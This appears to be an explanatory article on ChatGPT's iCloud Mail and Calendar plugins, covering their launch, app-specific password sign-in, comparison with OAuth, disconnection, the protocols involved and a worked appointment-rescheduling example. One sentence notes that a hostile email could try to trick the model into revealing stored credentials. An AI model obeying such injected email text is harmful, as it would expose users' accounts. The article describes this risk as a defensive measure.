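# ChatGPT's iCloud Mail and Calendar Plugins

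## What OpenAI released in October 2026

On 27 October 2026, OpenAI released the iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar plugins for ChatGPT, its AI assistant. They let ChatGPT look through a person's email and calendar in iCloud, Apple's online service, and make changes there on request. Both launched on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, on the web, in the desktop app and on iOS. A person can install either plugin without the other.

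iCloud stores Apple customers' data and keeps it the same on all their devices. iCloud Mail is its email service, with addresses that end in @icloud.com, @me.com or @mac.com. iCloud Calendar holds a person's appointments. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Access Your iCloud Mail and Calendar* (2026), the events that ChatGPT can now reach are those that show up in the iPhone's Calendar app or in any other company's app that uses iCloud Calendar. Most of the people who use these services own an iPhone, an iPad or a Mac.

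The plugins work with mail and calendars stored in iCloud, not with everything shown in Apple's similarly named Mail and Calendar apps. The Mail app can also display a Gmail or Outlook account, and the Calendar app can display a Google calendar. Someone who reads Gmail in Apple's Mail app needs the Gmail plugin rather than the iCloud Mail one, while someone who views an iCloud calendar in another company's app can still use the iCloud Calendar plugin.

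### Plugins, connected apps and workspaces

A plugin is a package that a user installs from a directory inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT*, it can contain skills, which are written instructions for carrying out a task, and connected apps, which link ChatGPT to an outside account. Some plugins also have templates that help administrators set up an app, or extensions that add forms and interactive views. Many contain only skills and connect to no outside account. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, written for a more technical audience, describes plugins as adding to what ChatGPT can do and skills as saving how the user wants it done.

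In the iCloud plugins, the connected app is the part that accesses the mailbox or calendar. After installing a plugin, the user must still authorise the connection with an app-specific password, a separate password that Apple generates for a single outside program. ChatGPT then uses the plugin whenever a request seems to call for it, and the user can also select it by typing @ and its name.

A workspace is a ChatGPT environment that an organisation runs for its members, such as a company on the Business or Enterprise plan or a university on the Edu plan. Its administrators decide which plugins members can install and, through separate controls, what the apps inside those plugins may do. Business workspaces start with apps switched on, while new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selection chosen by OpenAI. Members see the label "Disabled by admin" when an app is blocked.

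These controls affect what people can use at two campuses of the California State University. San José State enabled its plugins on the recommendation of the Chancellor's Office and its own information security office, and SJSU's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2026) lists Microsoft's and Google's mail and calendars among them. Chico State is stricter. Its *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT* states that nobody has the Microsoft connections by default and that people must file a support ticket to request them. So when OpenAI offers a plugin on all plans, a person with a private account can install it right away, but a student or an employee may have to ask first.

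### Plans, devices and exclusions

*Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of OpenAI's release notes, announces the plugins in a two-sentence entry for 27 October, with one sentence on what iCloud users can now do and one on the plans and devices. The entry is labelled "GA", for general availability, the software industry's usual term for a finished product rather than a trial version. By contrast, *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) marked the Zendesk and OneNote plugins as beta when OpenAI added them in early September.

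OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the help page with the fullest account of the launch, is worded a little more cautiously. It says the plugins "are rolling out globally to all ChatGPT plans", subject to workspace controls. "Rolling out" normally means that some accounts receive a feature before others. The page still had this wording in early December, more than five weeks after the release. The rollout may have been slow, but it is at least as likely that nobody had updated the sentence.

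Neither text lists Android among the platforms for the iCloud plugins. OpenAI probably left it out of this launch deliberately, since it names Android when a feature works there. Its note of 28 August 2026 on connecting several Google accounts, for instance, lists "web, desktop, iOS, and Android". Android phones can use other plugins, since the plugin directory is open to mobile users and OpenAI mentions the Android app in its instructions for finding it. OpenAI gives no reason for the omission and no date for adding Android. An Android owner with an iCloud address could presumably still use the plugins through ChatGPT's website, though OpenAI does not address that case.

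The announcement also does not distinguish between versions of the "desktop app". OpenAI makes the app for macOS and Windows, and has offered a public preview for Linux since August 2026.

OpenAI states on its help page that standalone Contacts and Reminders plugins "are outside this launch", and does not say whether it will release them later. Both new plugins can look up a person in the user's iCloud contacts but cannot edit the entry. ChatGPT already had a separate plugin for Google Contacts. The launch provides no support for Reminders, Apple's to-do lists.

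The help page still listed the same plans, devices and exclusions at the start of December 2026. The entries for 10 to 16 November in OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the Malay edition of the release notes, include no changes to the iCloud plugins.

### How ChatGPT came to reach personal accounts

By October 2026, ChatGPT had been able to read email from services other than iCloud for more than a year. OpenAI began connecting it to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts on 12 August 2025, starting with subscribers to Pro, the most expensive individual plan. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT now connects to Gmail, Calendar and Contacts* (2025) reported that Plus, Team, Enterprise and Education accounts would follow within weeks. Most of the connections OpenAI had added shortly before were to workplace tools rather than private inboxes. BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar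 and Contacts* mentions Dropbox, HubSpot, Notion, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams, among others.

OpenAI called these links "connectors" at the time. In October 2025 it introduced "apps", which let an outside company show its own interactive material inside a conversation, such as a map of houses for sale. The two terms overlapped, and in December 2025 OpenAI renamed connectors "apps" too. The same month it opened a directory where users could find and link apps on the web and on phones, as *ChatGPT transforms into a platform with new directory* (2025) described. The old term is still used in some places, including Chico State's guide, which explains that connectors are also apps.

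OpenAI's naming changed again on 9 July 2026, when a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory. *ChatGPT Web* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' summary of OpenAI's release notes for that day, records two other changes relevant to the iCloud plugins. OpenAI launched Work, a mode of ChatGPT for long tasks that draw on several apps and files and produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. It also merged ordinary chat, Work and Codex, its coding agent, into one desktop app. From then on, a user might want a plugin in any of the three.

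OpenAI turned to Apple's own services next, and on 20 August 2026 it released a plugin for Apple Messages that lets ChatGPT search and send texts from a Mac. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists prompts that OpenAI suggested for the plugin, including one to check the user's calendar and reply to a friend with some free evenings for dinner, and another to find birthdays in old messages and add them to the calendar. Both require a calendar that ChatGPT can access, and many Mac owners keep theirs in iCloud.

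Eight days later OpenAI let people on the supported paid plans connect several Google accounts at once, so that ChatGPT could check a work calendar and a private one together. ChatGPT could also connect to Outlook mail and calendars, and OpenAI maintains a help page on using them. This left iCloud as a noticeable gap in ChatGPT's support for the large consumer email services.

It is hard to measure how much this bothered people. John Voorhees, who writes about Apple software, describes his own case in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* (2026). Voorhees never liked Google Calendar but had been using it more for several months, primarily because of the "friction" in getting OpenAI's agents to use an iCloud calendar. The word suggests that there was a roundabout way to do it, but that it wasn't worth the trouble. This is one enthusiast's experience, and most iCloud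 users have probably never tried to give an AI agent their calendar. Still, it is a nuisance to spend more time in a calendar one dislikes because an assistant works better with it, and Voorhees set up the iCloud Calendar plugin immediately.

### What OpenAI announced and what the press added

OpenAI's release note lists four uses for the plugins: finding emails, catching up on the inbox, checking the schedule and updating calendar events. *iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins now work with ChatGPT* (Hall, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's post on X, which has much the same list and opens with "Much requested". OpenAI published no figures to support that. *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins* (Mangalam, 2026) called them "highly requested" later that day, but the phrase most likely came from the post and is not separate evidence of demand.

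Some press reports credited the plugins with more than those four uses, and they were partly right. MacRumors wrote that ChatGPT could send email and look up contacts. Neither ability is in the release note, though a cautious user would most want to know about sending email. OpenAI does claim both in the short plugin descriptions inside ChatGPT, which Voorhees copied out and which closely match the MacRumors account. *ChatGPT can work with your iCloud Mail and Calendar* (Campbell, 2026) stayed closer to the announcement, listing updating events and searching the inbox "among other things".

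AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now manage your iCloud Calendar and iCloud emails* (2026) claims that ChatGPT can use details from the inbox to schedule events. OpenAI's announcement describes only what each plugin does alone. The claim is a reasonable inference, since one plugin reads mail, the other creates events, and a person could install both, but it depends on the two plugins working together in one conversation.

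OpenAI's announcement referred to ChatGPT in general and did not mention Work, Codex or Dots, so it was unclear in the first days which parts of ChatGPT the plugins would work in. Dots are OpenAI's personal agents, which can act for a user without waiting for a prompt each time. Hall hoped the plugins would let iCloud users connect their mail and calendar to Dots for the first time, but noted that new ChatGPT features do not always work together at first and that this would need testing. Voorhees, whose original trouble had been with Codex and a Dot, reported setting up both plugins but did not say whether the Dot could then use them.

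The answer matters more for Dots than for ordinary chat, because an agent that acts unprompted may open a mailbox when its owner is not watching. It began to matter to more people on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI started extending Dots worldwide to Plus, its $20-a-month plan (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*).

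## How ChatGPT signs in to an iCloud account

To connect an iCloud account, the user creates an app-specific password on Apple's website and types it into ChatGPT along with an email address. Third-party mail and calendar programs sign in to iCloud in a similar way, as Hall pointed out on launch day. For Gmail or Outlook, the user instead approves ChatGPT on a Google or Microsoft page.

### Setting up the plugins

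Users do part of the setup at Apple and part in ChatGPT. Mailstrom, an email clean-up service whose customers need the same kind of password, explains Apple's menus. iMagazine's *ChatGPT połączy się z iCloud Mail i Kalendarzem* (2026) and OpenAI cover the steps in ChatGPT.

1. Turn on two-factor authentication for the Apple Account, so that signing in takes a one-time code as well as the password. Apple requires this on all new accounts, so it is mainly the owners of old ones who need to check.
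2. Sign in to Apple's account website, choose "Sign-In and Security", then "App-Specific Passwords", and generate a password. Apple asks for a label. "ChatGPT Calendar" will be easier to recognise in two years' time than "test".
3. In ChatGPT, open Settings, then Plugins, and select iCloud Mail or iCloud Calendar. Press "Install plugin" and, if ChatGPT offers it, "Connect". Very old versions of the iOS app may show "Apps" instead of "Plugins".
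4. Enter the email address that the plugin requires and the app-specific password. The main password of the Apple Account will not work here.
5. Do the same for the other plugin, if wanted.

### Why the two addresses can differ

In step 4, the Mail plugin requires the user's iCloud Mail address (@icloud.com, @me.com or @mac.com), while the Calendar plugin requires the primary email address of the Apple Account. OpenAI warns that the two addresses may differ, so it is easy to enter the wrong one.

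The two addresses differ because an Apple Account is separate from an iCloud mailbox. The account is a general login for Apple's services, and a person can open one with an address from any provider, including Gmail. The iCloud Mail address belongs to one mailbox. Apple's mail servers use that address to identify the user, and Apple's *iCloud Mail server settings for other email client apps* gives it, or the part before the @ sign, as the user name. A calendar belongs to the account, not to a mailbox, which is probably why the Calendar plugin needs the account's address, though neither Apple nor OpenAI gives the reason. Anyone who opened their Apple Account with an @icloud.com address enters the same address for both plugins.

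Suppose Ines opened her Apple Account with her Gmail address and added an @icloud.com address later. She generates an app-specific password, installs the iCloud Mail plugin and enters the Gmail address, because she has just used it to sign in to Apple's website. The connection fails because Apple's mail server has no mailbox under that address. The plugin connects once she enters the @icloud.com address, whereas generating a new password would not help. For the Calendar plugin, she has to enter the Gmail address.

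If Ines had never created an iCloud Mail address, she could still connect her calendar, but the Mail plugin would have no mailbox to open.

This kind of mistake also happens with other mail apps. *Email app passwords · iCloud*, a help page for the mail app BlueMail, lists the user name as the most common reason an iCloud setup fails. The problem is usually that Apple's incoming mail server often accepts only the first part of the address, while the outgoing server requires all of it. ChatGPT asks for the full address and presumably gives each server the form it requires.

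### What an app-specific password opens

Apple introduced app-specific passwords in September 2014. MacRumors (2014) reported that they were a feature of two-step verification, the forerunner of today's two-factor authentication, and that people with it turned on would need one for outside programs such as Outlook or Thunderbird from 1 October. Other accounts could keep using the main password until 15 June 2017, when Apple made app-specific passwords compulsory for all outside programs that access iCloud data. In an email quoted in MacRumors' *Third-Party Apps Will Need App-Specific Passwords for iCloud Access From June 15*, Apple said it would automatically sign out any program still using the main password.

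The separate password is meant to limit the damage from a theft. If hackers break into an outside program and steal the login details it holds, the main Apple password is still safe (Fortune, 2017). Hesse (2026), in *OpenAI verbindet ChatGPT mit iCloud Mail und Kalender*, likewise notes that plugin users do not have to give OpenAI their main password.

Despite its name, an app-specific password is not tied to one app. In *App-specific password*, a thread on Apple's user forum, someone asks how to specify the app and learns that there is no way to do it. The user picks a name for the password, and Apple accepts it from any program until the user revokes it. The password also has to work without a two-factor code, because many mail programs cannot ask for one. A thief would therefore need only the address and the app-specific password.

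Strong evidence suggests that one such password opens mail, calendars and contacts alike, though Apple does not seem to say so outright. Apple tells people to enter the same password for receiving and sending mail. Each ChatGPT plugin uses a single password to reach either mail and contacts or calendars and contacts. Apple also asks only for a label when it generates a password, so it cannot know which service the user has in mind.

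According to AppleToolBox, a site with guides to Apple products, outside apps can generally reach only those three kinds of data. One reader commented that they could find no official Apple source for this, but it is probably right, since Apple mentions only mail, contacts and calendars in its own explanations.

A user who wants to share only a calendar can install the Calendar plugin alone, which lets ChatGPT look at events and contacts but not mail. However, only OpenAI's software sets this limit. The password itself would very likely open the mailbox too, so anyone who stole it could read the user's email and send messages in their name. Generating a separate password for the calendar does not prevent this, because Apple offers only one kind. Separate passwords are still worth generating for someone who installs both plugins, since they can then cancel one and keep the other.

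A person who wants to keep ChatGPT out of their main account could open a second Apple Account, share the calendar with it and connect ChatGPT to that account instead. OpenAI does not say whether the plugin displays shared calendars, so this may not work. Most people would also find it too much trouble.

### How it compares with OAuth

OAuth is the standard behind the approval pages that Google and Microsoft use. The user signs in on the provider's page, reviews the access the app is requesting and approves it. The provider then issues the app a token, a string of characters that gives it limited access to the account. OAuth is the better method for most purposes, though the size of its advantage varies from point to point.

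Its main advantage is scope, meaning how much a single credential gives access to. OpenAI's list of the permissions ChatGPT uses with Microsoft accounts has separate entries for reading mail, sending mail and changing mailbox settings. Microsoft can therefore refuse to send a message for an app that only has permission to read. For Google accounts, OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that users must approve every permission requested for the apps they select, but can select fewer apps. A user can connect Google Calendar without Gmail, for example, and Google will enforce that limit. Apple offers no equivalent for app-specific passwords, which *Apple ID's two-factor and app-specific passwords leave a lot to be desired* complains about.

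The two methods differ less in storage, since both leave a secret with OpenAI. The *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which OpenAI wrote for business customers in June, states that ChatGPT "never sees passwords" and obtains only a token. The iCloud plugins, released four months later, do not fit that description because the user types a password into ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably has to keep the password, since Apple's servers require it each time ChatGPT signs in.

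OpenAI says in the whitepaper that it encrypts stored tokens and keeps them out of the text that the AI model reads, which makes it harder for a hostile email to trick the model into revealing them. OpenAI probably protects app-specific passwords at least as carefully, but the whitepaper does not mention them.

OAuth is also safer because its access tokens are short-lived. ChatGPT keeps a long-lived refresh token and uses it to obtain these access tokens, each of which OpenAI says it discards almost immediately after use. Someone who intercepts an access token has little time to exploit it, though stealing the refresh token would be more serious. With an app-specific password, ChatGPT has to send the password itself, which Apple will accept for as long as it stays on the user's list.

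The two methods are more evenly matched on revocation, since both let the user cut off one app at the provider without changing the main password. But the same developer noted that Google, GitHub and others show when each connected app last used an account, while Apple does not show whether an app-specific password is still in use. Someone who finds an old password labelled "Mail" has to guess what will stop working if they delete it. The post dates from when Apple still called the account an Apple ID, and Apple may have improved the page since.

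App-specific passwords have one advantage over OAuth, because a developer does not need Apple's approval to build a program that accepts them. OAuth works only if the provider recognises the app.

### Apple's own authorisation screen

Apple now also offers OAuth for iCloud data. Apple's *Access your iCloud Mail, Calendar and Contacts in third-party apps* describes the process for "supported" apps. The user enters their Apple Account email address, clicks "Allow" when Apple asks, and returns to the app. Apple offers app-specific passwords for apps that do not support OAuth, and tells users who switch to OAuth to revoke the old password.

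Microsoft Outlook is one of the supported apps. Kalvass (2025) announced in *It's now easier to access iCloud Mail, Calendar, and Contacts in Outlook* on 30 October that users of the new Outlook for Windows and of Outlook for Mac, iOS and Android would no longer need app-specific passwords. People who had already set up iCloud in Outlook would have to sign in again over the following months.

In the comments under the announcement, several people reported that Outlook kept asking them to sign in after the change, and one wrote that they could not go back to the old method because Outlook no longer recognised app-specific passwords. Another suspected that the cause was an Apple Account with a Hotmail address, and an Outlook specialist advised signing in with an iCloud address instead. These comments are weak evidence of how common the problems were, because people who sign in without trouble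 rarely comment. But they do suggest that the confusion over addresses would continue if ChatGPT switched to OAuth.

ChatGPT's plugins came out three days short of a year after that announcement, and they use passwords. Neither OpenAI nor Apple has explained why.

Most public information about who qualifies comes from *Apple Account authorization instead of app-specific-password*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. In the first post, the maker of an app that watches for scam emails said they could find no documentation on what makes an app "supported" or how to apply. An Apple support engineer pointed to a web form on which developers can express interest. A second developer, with a free Apple developer account, could not open the form and asked whether paying $99 a year for full membership would guarantee access or only a chance to apply. The engineer moved that question to another thread.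 When a third developer asked whether Apple was considering new requests at all, the engineer confirmed only that Apple is running a pilot programme and that the form lets it notify developers "when things change".

Apple has published no criteria or timetable for the pilot, and filling in the form does not get an app into it. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether OpenAI has asked to join.

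The third developer makes a connector, very similar to OpenAI's, that gives AI assistants read-only access to iCloud mail and calendars. The company reported that about 47% of interested users fail or give up at the app-specific password step, and that roughly another 10% succeed only after several attempts. If that is right, fewer than half get through without trouble. The company was trying to persuade Apple to let it into the pilot, and OpenAI may well guide people through the step better. But no other numbers are available on how hard the step is for ordinary users, and even half that failure rate would keep many people from using the plugins.

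### Why a server can read the data at all

OpenAI's servers could not read some kinds of iCloud data, whatever password they had, because the data is end-to-end encrypted. Only the user's own devices hold the keys, so even Apple cannot read it. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* lists 15 categories that have this protection by default, including saved passwords and health data. If the user turns on an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, the number rises to 25 and includes photos and notes.

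Mail, contacts and calendars are on neither list. Apple encrypts them on the way to its servers and while they are stored there, but it holds the keys, so it can supply a readable copy to any program that signs in correctly.

Apple says iCloud Mail isn't end-to-end encrypted because it has to exchange messages with other email systems. Contacts and calendars aren't either, it says, because they rely on CardDAV and CalDAV, which have no built-in support for end-to-end encryption. These are open standards that let different companies' programs read and change contacts and calendars.

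Advanced Data Protection, Apple's highest level of cloud security, therefore will not keep ChatGPT out of a mailbox or calendar. A partial exception is email encrypted with S/MIME, an optional standard for encrypting individual messages that Apple's own mail programs support. The plugin would presumably retrieve only scrambled text from those messages, but very few private users encrypt their email this way.

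Apple's servers can send readable data, so ChatGPT does not need an iPhone or a Mac to decrypt it. This is consistent with the plugins being available on the web and with Hesse's observation that the processing takes place at OpenAI and not solely on the user's device.

### How to disconnect

A user can end the connection through either ChatGPT or Apple. In ChatGPT, they open Settings, then Plugins, select the iCloud plugin, open the three-dot menu beside the connected account and choose "Disconnect". With Apple, they remove the password on the "App-Specific Passwords" screen where they generated it.

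An Apple account can have up to 25 app-specific passwords at once, and the owner can revoke them one by one or all together. These rules come from Apple's support article on app-specific passwords, which is quoted at length in a reply to *How do I remove app specific passwords?*, another thread on Apple's user forum. The table combines Apple's rules with OpenAI's.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
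|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the account in ChatGPT | ChatGPT's future access through that account | The password, which Apple still accepts, and the other iCloud plugin |
| Uninstall the plugin | Possibly all accounts connected through that plugin (ChatGPT shows a warning first) | The password, which Apple still accepts |
| Revoke the password at Apple | Every program that signs in with that password | Programs that have passwords of their own |
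| Change the main Apple password | Every program that signs in with any app-specific password | The plugins in ChatGPT's settings, which need new passwords |

Someone who has finished with a plugin should both disconnect it and revoke its password, because disconnecting it in ChatGPT leaves the password valid at Apple. iMagazine also recommends deleting the password, and describes this as its own advice. OpenAI says in its whitepaper that it typically deletes stored credentials after an app is switched off, but the passage is about tokens and predates the iCloud plugins. Once the user has revoked the password, any copy OpenAI still has will no longer work.

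If a user suspects theft, it makes sense to revoke the password at Apple first. This works even if the user cannot get into their ChatGPT account, and it shuts out any thief as well as ChatGPT.

Two other settings do not disconnect ChatGPT, though they may appear to. The "Account Data Sharing" page on Apple's account website lets people remove apps that they approved through the new authorisation screen. ChatGPT signs in with a password, so it should not appear there. OpenAI explains that changing an app's permissions in ChatGPT affects only when ChatGPT asks the user first, so the change does not remove any access. None of the steps in the table deletes what ChatGPT has already brought into a conversation.

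The last row of the table is the most likely to surprise people. If someone changes their Apple password for an unrelated reason, both plugins stop working, along with any other program that uses an app-specific password. They then have to generate new passwords and reconnect each plugin separately.

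## What ChatGPT can do with mail, events and contacts

Once a user has connected both plugins, ChatGPT can search, read and summarise their iCloud mail, write drafts and send messages. It can also find, create and change calendar events. It can look up people in the user's iCloud contacts but cannot edit contact details.

The table combines the one-line plugin descriptions that Voorhees copied from ChatGPT with OpenAI's release note, its help page and Hesse's news report.

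| Action | Plugin | Supported? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read messages | Mail | Yes | OpenAI's release note, Voorhees |
| Summarise messages | Mail | Yes | OpenAI's release note, Hesse |
| Write and edit drafts | Mail | Yes | Voorhees |
| Send email | Mail | Yes | Voorhees |
| Move messages or mark them as read | Mail | Probably | Inference from the description in Voorhees |
| Delete messages | Mail | Unclear | None found |
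| List calendars and find events | Calendar | Yes | Voorhees |
| Create events | Calendar | Yes | Voorhees, Hesse |
| Change events | Calendar | Yes | OpenAI's release note, Voorhees |
| Delete events | Calendar | Unclear | None found |
| Look up a contact | Both | Yes | OpenAI's help page, Voorhees |
| Add or edit a contact | Neither | No | OpenAI's help page |

A good source matters most for the claim that ChatGPT can send email, because a user cannot reliably take back a sent message. OpenAI's description of the Mail plugin includes the words "send email". TecStudio's *ChatGPT invade iCloud Mail e Calendar* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT can write and send iCloud messages, but it adds little because it credits the story to another news site, iDrop News. Voorhees set up the Mail plugin but did not report sending anything with it. The evidence for sending is therefore OpenAI's description,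 which is a good source for what the plugin is meant to do but not for how well it works.

### Moving, deleting and attaching

OpenAI also says that the Mail plugin can "manage messages and drafts", which is vaguer. In a mail program, managing messages usually means moving them between folders, marking them as read and deleting them. In Outlook, ChatGPT can already browse folders, mark messages as read or unread and move them in supported shared mailboxes, according to OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT*. It can probably do the same in iCloud.

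It is unclear whether ChatGPT can delete iCloud mail. SJSU lists deleting messages and making bulk changes among the Gmail features it does not make available, which suggests that ChatGPT can do both in Gmail where administrators allow it. OpenAI may have given the iCloud plugin the same abilities or withheld them as too risky. Until OpenAI says more, it is safer to assume that ChatGPT can delete iCloud mail.

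The description of the Calendar plugin is more specific: ChatGPT can "create or change events". It doesn't mention deleting them. SJSU also withholds event deletion for Google Calendar, so OpenAI may have left it out of the iCloud plugin on purpose. If so, a user who asks ChatGPT to cancel an appointment will have to delete it in Apple's Calendar app.

OpenAI does not mention attachments in either description. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* was written when ChatGPT could send only from Gmail and Outlook accounts. The reviewer had ChatGPT write and send a message but could not attach a file. ChatGPT sends only plain text from shared Outlook mailboxes. The iCloud plugin may have similar limits. If so, it could answer a dentist's email but not return a completed form.

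### Contacts and other settings

The contact lookup mainly saves the user from typing addresses. If a user asks ChatGPT to email Marta, it can find her address in their iCloud contacts. Each plugin has its own lookup, so this works even if the user has installed only one of them.

Workspace administrators can limit which actions ChatGPT can take. SJSU lets its members use ChatGPT to search Gmail and write drafts, but not to send or forward email, and to create and update Google Calendar events, but not to delete them. Another organisation could presumably set similar limits on the iCloud Mail plugin.

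OpenAI says that Live, ChatGPT's voice mode, works with the plugins available to the account, so users can also make requests aloud. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which produces long reports, can use some connected apps as sources, but OpenAI does not say whether the iCloud plugins are among them. Using an app may count toward the user's plan limits, which is most likely to affect people on the free plan.

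### How a request becomes an action

The AI model behind ChatGPT accesses mail and calendar data only through tools, which are small pieces of software that each do one job, such as searching mail or changing an event. Engineers call this tool calling.

The developer first describes each tool to the model, giving its name, its purpose and the details it needs, called arguments. A mail search might need a sender and a date. When the user makes a request, the model picks a tool and writes out the arguments. Ordinary software contacts the server and returns the result to the model as text. The model may then call another tool, answer the user or propose a change, which may need the user's approval. This cycle can repeat several times for one request.

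OpenAI's one-line descriptions do not name the individual tools in the iCloud plugins, but other companies' products suggest what they might be. Glama, a directory of tools for AI assistants, lists an unofficial integration for iCloud Mail. It has separate tools for searching messages, reading one, reading a whole conversation, previewing a new email, saving a draft and sending. Because saving and sending are separate, the model sends an email only if it calls the sending tool, and a developer can require approval for that tool alone.

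Developers also decide how much of each message the model can read. One example comes from Nylas, which sells developers a common interface to many email and calendar services. The sample code in its *Build a ChatGPT email plugin* fetches up to 50 unread messages but gives the model only the ID, sender, subject and first 200 characters of each. The model then requests the full text of the few that seem relevant. Nylas says this cuts the data by about 80%, which makes each round cheaper and faster.

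The disadvantage is that the model has very little text to go on when it chooses which messages to open. If an email begins with a greeting and a notice about parking, the first 200 characters may not include the important part. OpenAI may use a different method, but any assistant that searches a large mailbox has to leave most of it unread.

The model may pick the wrong tool, fill in a wrong date or misread a result, and the software around it may return only some of the matching messages. The user often cannot tell from ChatGPT's answer which has happened. For example, "I found no email from your dentist" could mean that there is no such email or that the search was too narrow.

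### The protocols behind the plugins

The tools need a way to communicate with Apple's servers. Four open protocols cover everything on OpenAI's list:

- IMAP is for stored mail. A program can use it to list folders, search them, fetch messages, mark them as read, move or delete them, and save drafts. It cannot send email with it.
- SMTP is for sending. It passes a finished message to a server for delivery and gives no access to the mailbox.
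- CalDAV is for calendars. A program can list a person's calendars, fetch the events in a given period, and create, replace or delete events.
- CardDAV is for address books. It lets a program search and read contacts, and also add, change or delete them.

Apple's published settings for other mail programs list an IMAP server for incoming mail and an SMTP server for outgoing mail. Nylas confirms that iCloud also provides CalDAV calendars and a CardDAV address book.

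ChatGPT very probably uses IMAP and CalDAV, as TecStudio says, but this is an inference. OpenAI does not name any protocols in its release note or help page, and TecStudio does not quote OpenAI. According to Nylas' *How to list iCloud email messages*, Apple has no public programming interface for iCloud Mail, so outside software has to use IMAP with an app-specific password. ChatGPT asks for this kind of password. Truto's *Connect Apple Calendar to ChatGPT* says that iCloud Calendar likewise runs entirely on CalDAV. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT presumably sends mail through SMTP and looks up contacts through CardDAV, though TecStudio mentions neither.

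Nylas and Truto both sell software that spares developers from handling these protocols, so they have a reason to stress how awkward the protocols are, but the difficulties they describe are specific. Truto says that Apple spreads iCloud accounts over hundreds of servers, and that a program needs several requests just to find a user's calendars. Nylas' *How to create iCloud calendar events* warns that iCloud does not support requests for the "primary" calendar, so developers have to fetch the list of calendars and pick one. This fits with OpenAI naming "List iCloud calendars" as one of its plugin's abilities.

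The protocols also allow more than OpenAI offers. CardDAV lets a program edit contacts, so OpenAI probably chose to make contact lookup read-only. If the Calendar plugin really cannot delete events, that is probably OpenAI's choice too. OpenAI could therefore add these actions in its own software, quite possibly without asking users for a new password.

### An example: moving a dental appointment

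Suppose Ines, who lives in Madrid, has connected both plugins. On Friday 4 December 2026, her dental clinic, Clínica Sol, emails her that it has moved her check-up from Wednesday to Thursday at 14:30. The next day she tells ChatGPT that Clínica Sol has moved her check-up and asks it to update her calendar and draft a reply.

ChatGPT needs both plugins for this, and AppleInsider reported that they can work together. The table shows a plausible sequence of steps, with fictional details that resemble the ones the third-party tools use.

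| Step | What the tool sends to iCloud | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the email | Search for "Clínica Sol" since 28 November | Two messages with their IDs, dates, subjects and opening words: a reminder from 1 December and "Change to your appointment" from 4 December |
| 2. Read it | The ID of the message from 4 December | The full text, which moves the check-up on Wednesday 9 December to "Thursday at 14:30" |
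| 3. Find the event and check for a clash | A request for all events on 9 and 10 December, in every calendar | "Dentist", Wednesday, 10:00–10:30; "Lunch with Marta", Thursday, 12:30–13:45 |
| 4. Change the event | The ID of "Dentist", with a new start (10 December, 14:30), a new end (15:00) and the time zone (Madrid) | Confirmation that the server has saved the change |
| 5. Prepare the reply | The clinic's address, a subject and the text "Thursday at 14:30 suits me, thank you", saved as a draft | Confirmation that the message is in the Drafts folder |

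#### Finding and reading the email

In step 1, ChatGPT could open the wrong message. The reminder from 1 December also mentions the check-up, but gives the old time. If ChatGPT reads only that message, it will conclude that the calendar is already correct. It could also miss a later correction from the clinic unless it reads the whole conversation.

The search might also miss the right email. IMAP matches words rather than meanings, so the model has to guess which words the sender used. Ines helped by naming the clinic. If she had written only "my dentist", ChatGPT might have searched for "dentist" and "appointment" and missed an email in Spanish about a "revisión". Adding search terms can make this worse. In the iCloud Mail tool on Glama, for instance, a message has to match every filter. A basic IMAP search also covers only one folder, so a program that checks only the inbox will not find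 an email that iCloud has put in Junk.

OpenAI acknowledges this kind of problem for Outlook, warning that a broad search or summary may be incomplete. If an email is missing from the results, it advises users to try a narrower date range and a distinctive sender, subject or keyword, which should help with iCloud too. ChatGPT is more likely to find yesterday's email from Clínica Sol than to give a complete account of everything the clinic has sent in five years. Some services also keep only recent messages ready to search, such as Nylas, which has a 90-day cache for iCloud mail. There is no sign that OpenAI has such a cut-off, but a user might not notice if it did.

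Even with the right email open, ChatGPT has to work out which Thursday the clinic means. It should count from the date of the email, which gives 10 December. If Ines had not asked until 12 December, counting from the day of her request would put the check-up on 17 December, when she had already missed it.

#### Checking for a clash

A repeating event is easy to overlook in step 3. If Ines has had a pottery class every Thursday at 14:00 since September, her calendar normally stores it as one event with a repeat rule. The software has to use that rule to work out that the class also falls on 10 December. If the software looks only at the stored start date, ChatGPT will tell her that the afternoon is free.

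Long lists of events can cause a similar gap. Nylas' *How to list iCloud calendar events* explains that its interface returns up to 50 events at a time by default, and a program has to request the rest. A search covering two days in December is unlikely to reach that limit, but a search for a free afternoon over the next three months could.

An event on a shared calendar may not show who has to attend. Suppose the family calendar has "School pick-up" on Thursday at 14:45. This is a clash only if it is Ines's turn to go rather than her partner's, so ChatGPT would do best to mention the event and let her decide. It also cannot check calendars she has not connected, such as a work calendar she keeps with Google, so "no clash" means only that ChatGPT found none in the calendars it searched.

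#### Changing the event

An error in the time zone could make Ines an hour late. Madrid is one hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter. If the tool sends 14:30 as a UTC time, her calendar will show the appointment at 15:30. The email gives no end time, so ChatGPT has to assume the check-up will still last half an hour.

ChatGPT might also create a new event without deleting the old one, leaving Ines with two dental appointments in her calendar. If the check-up is part of a repeating series, ChatGPT has to change only that occurrence. Glama's *icloud-calendar-mcp*, an unofficial tool for iCloud calendars, has separate options for changing one occurrence and the whole series.

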